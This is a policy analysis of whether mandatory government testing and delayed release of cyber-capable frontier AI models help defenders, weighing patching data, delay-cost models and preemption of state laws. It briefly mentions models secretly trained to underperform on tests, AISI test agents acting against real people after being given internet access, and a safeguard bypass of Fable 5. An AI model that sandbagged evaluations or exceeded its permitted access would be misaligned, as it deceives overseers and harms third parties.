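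### What would justify a mandatory gate

The case for a gate would be much stronger if somebody measured the tests' error rates. An agency could give its testers a set of models whose abilities it knew, including some that a developer had secretly trained to underperform, and count the mistakes. It could also ask two teams to examine the same model separately. If the teams usually reached the same verdict within 30 days, and more time and money rarely changed it, a developer could hardly object that the review was arbitrary.

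Officials could also check the tests against later events by recording each verdict and comparing it with the bypasses and attacks that followed. If models that passed caused serious harm as often as models that failed, the testing requirement would be delaying releases with no benefit. Evidence that testers regularly missed deliberately hidden abilities would also count heavily against the requirement, because the most worrying models would be the most likely to pass.

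Present tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs, and those successes show capability even if the models knew they were being tested. A failure may mean only that the testers had too little time or that the model held back. This evidence supports mandatory testing and, when a model does very well, a delay until someone has checked its safeguards. It doesn't support treating a poor score as proof of safety that excuses the developer from monitoring the model afterwards.

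A review also needs testers who can keep working. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own exercises, which tested seven models in 122 runs, had acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could work more like human attackers, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar accident at the NSA could easily use up the 60 days that Gottheimer's bill allows for a review.

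## Whether a delay helps defenders more than attackers

Even an error-free review would delay a new model's public release by a month or two. The delay makes people safer only if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders their best hacking models, or the most sensitive functions of those models, before anyone else. The results are the best public evidence of what defenders achieve with a head start.

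### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it publicly. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to organisations whose software or services many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The programme began with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June. In May, Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, which would leave defenders limited time.

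The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards. The first partners therefore had a head start of 63 days. For the hacking functions themselves, the head start has never ended, because Anthropic's public models still block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On 6 October the company merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes the three levels of access:

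- Defense Access covers incident response, the study of malicious software and the checking of flaws. Hospitals, utilities, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Only organisations can apply, and a decision takes a few weeks.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, telephone networks and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

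Anthropic tested the access levels on simulated multi-step attacks. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times, as often as it did without any safeguards. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access under a false identity would therefore have a powerful tool. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, and requires customers to let it keep records of their use.

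### OpenAI's restricted functions

OpenAI has mostly held back functions instead of whole models. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been struggling because frontier models refused so many of their requests. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers of GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue, one of its programmes for approved defenders, once it is confident that the model helps defence without adding too much risk.

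Withholding only a model's attack functions deprives users of much less than delaying the whole model would. A hospital can use Astra to write letters and summarise research while OpenAI holds those functions back. But a small software company outside the programme can't use them and has no say in when it will be able to.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders everywhere need frontier models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. OpenAI has a commercial reason to stress urgency, since, according to Fortune, it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The strength of the argument depends on how quickly defenders use the models to fix vulnerabilities.

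### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

The clearest figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
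| Flaws that human reviewers confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers don't announce.

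In May Anthropic gave a more encouraging average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 that Anthropic had reported, and so leaves out the slowest cases. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Companies patch flaws faster when they own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

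Partners' results are harder to judge. Todd reports that some partners told Anthropic in a survey that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. Fewer than half of these partners disclosed how many they had patched. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the patches at more than 9,300 and says the data came from only 33 organisations. Partners must have fixed more than the roughly 7 per cent of flaws that these figures imply, because many that reported flaws didn't report patches.

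VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is partly assessing a rival source. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until a waiting period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger never includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

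Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the details. The fingerprint can't show that a flaw is serious. But on 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", even though it had a strong incentive to present Glasswing as a success.

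A released patch also protects nobody until people install it. In the meantime, it can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker repaired. Security researchers therefore usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. A delay that ends when the patches come out would end while hospitals and utilities are still vulnerable and attackers can learn from the patches.

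### How dangerous the flaws are

If most of the flaws are harmless, a delay to fix them achieves little. The human reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they had checked by November, but these include real mistakes that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service didn't describe vulnerabilities, and rated six others low severity.

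Models also tend to overstate the severity of the flaws they find. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a check of 27 findings in which the model had rated 13 too high and one too low. In Anthropic's larger sample from May, reviewers confirmed that 62 per cent of the flaws the model had rated high or critical were that severe.

Attackers exploit few flaws of any kind. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of what would happen after an unrestricted release, because most attackers didn't have Mythos, and a model that makes exploits easier to develop would probably make more flaws worth attacking.

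### A simple model of the best delay

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers, although the following model is only an illustration and its values are invented. A developer gives a new model to defenders and releases it to everyone *D* days later. There are *N* serious flaws that the model can find, and defenders patch the same proportion of the remaining flaws each day, which leaves *N*·exp(−*D*/*T*) open at release. *T* measures how slow patching is: after *T* days, 37 per cent of the flaws are still open. Each flaw open at release costs *h* dollars on average, and each day of delay costs *B* dollars in lost benefits. The total cost is:

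*B*·*D* + *h*·*N*·exp(−*D*/*T*)

Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as the flaws that defenders patch that day would have caused more than *B* dollars of damage. The total cost is therefore lowest when:

*D* = *T*·ln(*hN*/(*TB*))

If this is negative, the best delay is zero.

Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws, *T* is 60 days and each open flaw costs $1 million. Defenders patch about 17 flaws on the first day, which prevents about $17 million of damage. If each day of delay costs $20 million, waiting is never worthwhile. The best delay is about 31 days if each day costs $10 million, and about 72 days if each day costs $5 million.

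Even a worthwhile delay can bring only a small gain. If each day of delay costs $10 million, releasing the model immediately costs $1 billion, while waiting 31 days lowers the total to about $907 million. Waiting 60 days costs $968 million, which gives up about two thirds of the saving, and waiting more than about 67 days is worse than not waiting at all. On these assumptions, a 30-day review would be close to ideal, and extending it by 30 days would be a mistake unless the review had found something serious.

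The next table shows the best delay under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | *B* = $5 million | *B* = $10 million | *B* = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 72 days | 31 days | No delay |
| Each open flaw costs $200,000 | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| Defenders with access can fix only half the flaws | 31 days | No delay | No delay |
| Patching takes three times as long | 19 days | No delay | No delay |
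| 5,000 serious flaws | 169 days | 127 days | 86 days |
| 5,000 flaws, and attackers get an equal model after 120 days | 120 days | 120 days | 86 days |

The $1 million figure for *h* would be right if, for example, attackers exploited one flaw in a hundred and each exploited flaw caused $100 million of damage. At the rate VulnCheck observed, each would have to cause about $220 million. That is possible for a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, but implausible for most flaws.

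The 60-day figure for *T* looks optimistic for open-source software. If maintainers patched the same share of their outstanding reported flaws each day, Anthropic's figures for May to November would imply a *T* of roughly 900 days. With 1,000 flaws, no delay would then be worthwhile at any of the three daily costs. For companies that repair their own code with a model's help, *T* could easily be a few weeks. A delay therefore does more good for flaws in large software makers' products than for flaws in code that volunteers maintain.

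Delaying a release can be worthwhile even when patching is slow, because the benefit of each day's wait depends on the total damage it prevents. If there are enough dangerous flaws, the repairs made each day prevent enough damage to outweigh the downsides of waiting.

Money spent on faster patching may also achieve more than the delay. In the $10 million example, the best delay saves $93 million compared with an immediate release, and halving *T* to 30 days would save a further $245 million. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund would address the slowest part of the process if it helped maintainers review and install repairs, while more scanning would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

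### When the delay keeps defenders out too

The calculation assumes that defenders can use the new AI model throughout the delay. If they can't, they patch no additional flaws, the damage at release stays at *hN*, and each day of delay adds *B* to the total. It is then best not to delay, unless someone uses the time to improve the AI model's safeguards or finds out that it is too dangerous to release. In the example, a 30-day delay without access would cost $300 million and close none of the flaws.

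The June executive order creates such a period because it gives the government 30 days with the model before the developer shares it with trusted partners. If the developer holds the model back only for that review, hospitals and software makers lose a month of repairs. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent the month preparing the launch anyway. Officials could avoid most of the loss by letting a few large software makers start at the same time as the government. A halt can also reduce the time defenders have for repairs, as it did in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 from the defenders who were using it.

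Defenders without the newest model can still search with older ones. The table's row where patching takes three times as long could describe their situation. In that row, a delay is worthwhile only if little is lost with each day of waiting, and even then only for less than three weeks.

During a delay, giving some defenders access is more common than giving none. If the delay costs $10 million a day, the defenders in the programme must be able to fix more than 60 per cent of the flaws for any delay to be worthwhile. Large software makers can probably fix many of the most important flaws, because one repair by Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. They can't repair software written specially for a water company, so Anthropic's decision to accept municipal utilities and regional hospitals makes a delay more useful. But each new member is another organisation from which a criminal could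 steal access.

### How soon attackers get an equal model

A delay helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. Suppose attackers get one *L* days after defenders do, perhaps because a foreign developer publishes its model's parameters. They can then exploit any flaws that are still unfixed, and each further day of delay costs *B* without preventing that damage. The best delay is therefore the shorter of *L* and the result of the formula. If *L* is 30 days in the $5 million example, the best delay falls from 72 days to 30. It still saves about $240 million, down from about $340 million.

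Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability. The UK AI Security Institute puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. On either estimate, *L* is longer than the delays in the original example. Most attackers would catch up during a wait of a year, but not during a wait of one to three months.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between about August and November 2026. That head start was long enough for Mozilla but too short for many other open-source projects. On 2 November, nearly 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched, and human reviewers hadn't yet looked at most of the possible flaws.

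The lag could be much shorter for simpler tasks. flyingpenguin (2026), a security blog hostile to Anthropic's claims, cites a test in which eight of eight open-weight models, one of which cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The testers knew that the flaw was there, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code. Still, *L* may be close to zero for flaws that a cheap model can spot. Anthropic itself argued this when it reported that Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws behind the Fable 5 dispute.

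The evidence that a delay favors defenders is better for writing exploits than for finding flaws. In a test described by Help Net Security, Mythos Preview made five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 181 of the 250 attempts produced a working exploit. The model started from known crashes, so the test doesn't show that it could break into an up-to-date browser. But turning a crash into a working attack used to require a specialist. Holding back this ability makes more sense than holding back the ability to find flaws, because many more defenders need that one.

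Both estimates of the lag are also averages, but the first capable attacker matters more than the average one. A foreign intelligence service could use a model before the developer releases it, or steal an American one. For such a service, *L* could be a few weeks, however long it is for criminals who rely on published models.

### What the lag means for competition with China

Opponents of licensing argue that Chinese developers won't wait while American companies do. This argument is stronger against a slowdown in development than against a staged release. If American developers stop training new models for two months while Chinese developers continue, the American lead can shrink by up to two months. If American developers only postpone the public release, they can keep improving the model and using it themselves, and let American defenders use it too.

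A later public release may also lengthen *L* a little. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is harder before the stronger model is public. Anthropic's report on misuse describes one attempt to copy a model's abilities this way. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on copying, so this is a modest point in favour of delay.

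Delay makes American developers less competitive, since customers who can't get an American model may choose a Chinese one and stay with it. *B* should include both these lost sales and the benefits that customers miss, and estimates of it differ widely. Restricting only the hacking functions would lose far fewer customers, because few buy a model to write exploits.

The lag also limits what an American delay can achieve alone. If a Chinese developer publishes the parameters of an equally capable model five months later, criminals everywhere will be able to use it, including those who attack Chinese hospitals. If the United States and China agreed that their developers would give major software makers access to such models before publishing them, the head start would be longer than an American rule alone could provide. China would have reason to agree, since its companies and agencies use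 much of the same open-source software. But its government might not want American software makers to see its best models first, and an exploit is more useful to an intelligence service before anyone patches the flaw.

Without an agreement, American officials should aim to have repairs finished within the lag. If the lag fell to one month, a 60-day review would continue after waiting had stopped helping defenders, and faster patching would matter even more.

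### What economists' models assume

Economists who study when society should hold back a risky technology reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning and harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a planner who decides how fast each part of the economy adopts a technology that might lead to disaster. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe. Sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back after a disaster, so waiting has value. The best policy is to start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Hacking ability fits that condition fairly well, since a model that is better at finding flaws can also do more harm.

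In that model, the planner learns simply by waiting. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, which makes it more attractive, especially if it can be reversed. Fable 5's history supports this view, because a bypass was revealed within two days of its release, after thousands of hours of testing had not settled whether one was possible. Anthropic could also switch Fable 5 off, which no developer can do with an open-weight model.

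The two papers also help explain why staged release can work. Selected defenders use the model for real work, which produces some of the learning that Gans wants, and the developer can still withdraw access. But the developer can't learn from defenders how criminals would misuse the model, so a trial with a small group of trusted users can't replace experience after a public release.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also implies that the sectors with the most to lose should generally adopt a technology later. Project Glasswing did the opposite by starting with banks and the makers of operating systems. Both approaches can be right because Acemoglu and Lensman consider harm from a sector's own use of the technology, whereas a bank faces attack whether or not it uses the AI model, and early access helps it prepare.

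*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) weighs economic growth against the risk that AI causes human extinction. The result depends heavily on how much people who are already rich benefit from becoming richer. If extra income keeps adding a good deal to their welfare, enormous growth can justify about a one-in-three chance of extinction in Jones's model. If the benefit falls off faster, as economists often assume, growth justifies very little risk. The acceptable risk is then much higher if AI also helps people live longer.

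Jones's result is a poor guide to a 30-day delay. In his basic model, each year of using AI carries the same danger, so a temporary pause would gain nothing, whereas in the hacking example each day of delay leaves fewer flaws to exploit. His work is more relevant to the value of *h* when a model might escape control. If *h* includes even a small chance of extinction, the answer depends less on patching speed than on how society values that risk.

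None of these three models includes a rival who gets the technology anyway after *L* days. Adding one would shorten the useful delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, much as it does in the simple example.

Older research on software flaws bears on another assumption, that *T* stays the same however long the delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) analyses how long a researcher should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. In its model, makers without a deadline patch later than is best for society, because their customers bear much of the damage, and a disclosure deadline makes them patch sooner. A fixed release date for an AI model could have the same effect on software companies, while an open-ended delay would give them less reason to hurry. A deadline can't do much to speed up volunteers who already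 have more reports than they can handle.

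## What the rules cost

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on what each day of it costs, and rules can be expensive even when they delay nothing. Their costs fall into four groups:

- paperwork and staff, including the people who write safety plans and deal with auditors;
- delay, which costs the developer sales and its users the benefits of a better model;
- projects that nobody starts because the rules make them too expensive or risky;
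- weaker competition, if large companies can absorb the other costs and small ones can't.

### Paperwork and staff

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. In analyzing SB 53, the California Legislature looked at costs to state agencies and described the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections as unknown but potentially significant.

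The nearest comparison is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, says the department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers in a study of privacy rules, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

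Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. One of them was CCIA, a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The head of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The official figure could be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a federal audit of such estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

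These figures cover only reporting. A developer also has to pay for tests, security and, under some laws, auditors. The last row of the table therefore adds an invented figure for a full programme, based on 50 specialists at $400,000 each and $5 million for auditors.

| Yearly cost | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,500 (official hours for quarterly reports) | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0002% |
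| $815,500 (highest outside guess for the same reports) | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.004% |
| $25 million (invented full programme) | 50% | 5% | 0.13% |

The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. A company just above that line would notice the cost of a full programme, but the largest developers hardly would. A company with $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. At that minimum, $25 million is about 7.5 per cent of the company's average yearly AI spending. The added cost is smaller for developers that already write safety plans and test their models.

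Estimates for the EU's AI Act are higher but don't apply well to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17 per cent of the total cost of an AI system, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, 17 per cent would be about $170 million, while €400,000 would be less than 0.05 per cent of the development cost. The 17 per cent estimate was also made before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which cites the same estimates, warns that high costs give companies a reason to obey the letter of the Act while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

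The total cost of a law can depend more on how many companies it covers than on how many hours of work each must do. The frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, while California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. Rinehart reports that the state's economists put the first-year cost of a privacy risk assessment at only $6,768 per business, but if every covered business had to do one, the total would be $354 million.

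### What a day's delay costs

For each day that a new model is delayed, its developer loses the extra sales the model would have brought, less the cost of the computing needed to serve them. Dividing the developer's yearly revenue by 365 overstates this loss, because customers keep paying for older models in the meantime. For a developer with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue, that method would give a loss of $100 million a day. Users lose the benefit they would have got from the new model beyond what they would have paid for it.

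Let *R* be the developer's daily revenue, *u* the proportion by which the new model would raise it, *m* the share of those extra sales left after running costs, and *v* the benefit that users get beyond each dollar they pay. A day's delay then costs:

*R*·*u*·(*m* + *v*)

No leading developer appears to publish what a single model earns, so the values here are invented. Suppose *R* is $100 million, *m* is 50 per cent and *v* is 1.

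| Case | Developer's lost profit per day | Users' lost benefit per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model raises sales by 10% | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Small upgrade raises sales by 3% | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Large advance raises sales by 30% | $15 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| Only the hacking functions wait, and they bring in a twentieth of the 10% | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.75 million |

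In the first case, total revenue overstates the developer's loss by a factor of 20. Delay still costs much more than paperwork. If the developer released four such models a year and a review held each for 30 days, it would lose $600 million in profit, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue. The hypothetical compliance programme would cost it less than 0.1 per cent of revenue.

The developer may also lose existing customers. If each day of delay sent 0.01 per cent of them to a rival for a year, it would cost the developer another $1.8 million in profit. The United States loses little of this if the rival is American, but more if it is Chinese.

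Total revenue is a better guide for a company with nothing else to sell. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $6 million a month would use up a fifth of its money during a 60-day review of its first model. The same delay can therefore hurt a small company more than a large one.

### What European privacy law did to apps and investment

The best evidence on abandoned projects comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European start-ups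 with American ones. Weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. Investors may have postponed some of those deals instead of abandoning them.

The result for apps is little evidence about the state frontier laws, because the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a person who writes apps alone, while the frontier laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier version of California's bill, puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up. The GDPR is a closer comparison for the AI LEAD Act, which would expose AI companies of every size to lawsuits. The result for investment may be slightly more relevant to the frontier laws, because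 people who invest in a small developer hope it will grow large enough for the heavier duties to apply.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, though most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals and insurers began to insist on audited models, because a small developer without an audit might lose customers even if the law didn't require one.

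### AI products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have reached the EU months after they reached other markets:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information;
- Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the same regulator objected to its plans for training on users' posts, and launched it there in March 2025;
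- Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after it had launched them in the United States, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

These delays show that companies will hold a product back when they don't know what a regulator will accept, though Apple was also in a wider dispute with the European Commission over the competition law and had a reason to blame that law. The delays are weaker evidence about safety rules for frontier models, because the disputes concerned privacy and competition, and all three products launched before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those duties don't make a developer wait for approval. A mandatory review with unpredictable criteria would be more likely to cause delays like these than a duty to publish a plan.

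### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in the American debate concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

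Wagener calculates the tax revenue in three steps:

1. He takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year.
2. He multiplies the extra GDP in each year by 17.3 per cent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects.
3. He adds up the ten years and credits the whole amount to preemption.

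The third step applies a forecast to the wrong comparison. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) compares an economy with AI to one without it, but Wagener uses its forecast as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it. His total is therefore right only if AI would add nothing to the American economy for ten years unless Congress overrode state laws. Wagener predicts only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption.

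Arnon also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. That is less than the tax revenue Wagener expects from preemption alone, although the two aren't strictly comparable because deficits also depend on spending. The next table shows how the gain from preemption shrinks if state laws would prevent only part of AI's benefits.

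| Share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent | Gain from preemption, using CCIA's tax figure | Gain from preemption, using Arnon's deficit figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $400 billion |
| 25% | $140 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | $5.6 billion | $4 billion |

Nobody seems to have measured the true share. For laws that apply only to a handful of developers and don't delay their releases, 1 per cent is more plausible than 25 per cent.

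The procurement figure is also probably too high. Wagener assumes that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 per cent. He multiplies the two to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. But if half of the contractors' staff already used AI, 20 per cent more users would mean another tenth of the staff, and the saving would be half as large. He also expects competition to make contractors pass their savings on to the government.

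Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion. By November the tax portion had nearly tripled, from $204 billion to $561 billion, even though he had switched to a lower growth forecast. In May he had counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, while in November he had the yearly gain grow from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035.

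The US Chamber of Commerce makes a similar case for small businesses. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) estimate that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030 if Colorado's AI law applied nationwide. They also report that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state laws. But Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by businesses that use AI, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026. The Chamber's example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI has little to do with SB 53, which places no duties on coffee shops.

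### The fight over preemption

Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. The Senate voted to remove it on 1 July by 99 to 1. Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the debate showed lasting pressure to centralise power over new technologies.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The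 order can still influence states through lawsuits and funding. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models, but not on laws about how people use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill's own transparency and audit requirements would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that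 state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

Some supporters of federal rules thought the draft's preemption was too sweeping. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but says the preemption would make it do more harm than good. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in June. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith).

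Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws, and regulate the businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at the laws in California, New York, and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. Congress should state in the text whether the clause covers existing laws, because otherwise companies and states will have to settle the question in court.

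Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace that clause with floor preemption, under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. This would protect states that want stricter rules, but somebody has to decide which rules are stricter. Suppose federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours and no audit, while a state requires a yearly audit and a report within 15 days. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could reasonably find either one stricter. If it compared them duty by duty, the federal deadline and the state audit would both apply.

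A floor would not give the industry the single standard it wants. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Butler suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own duties, though companies would face stricter rules everywhere.

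### Whether the state frontier laws conflict

A company can apparently obey all the frontier laws at once, so they don't conflict in the strict sense. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California's main duties apply above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York's law and Fiefia's Utah bill set much the same thresholds. A developer that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

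The main cost today is duplication. If all 50 states demanded reports like those in the Commerce Department's proposal, and a developer wrote every one from scratch, the work would take 16,650 hours a year, based on the official estimate of hours. It would cost about $1.7 million, or a third of one per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. In practice the developer would reuse most of the work.

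The laws could diverge, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write detailed rules themselves, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. If the two states came to define catastrophic risk differently, a developer might have to assess the same model twice. Another state could also require a different kind of audit than Illinois will.

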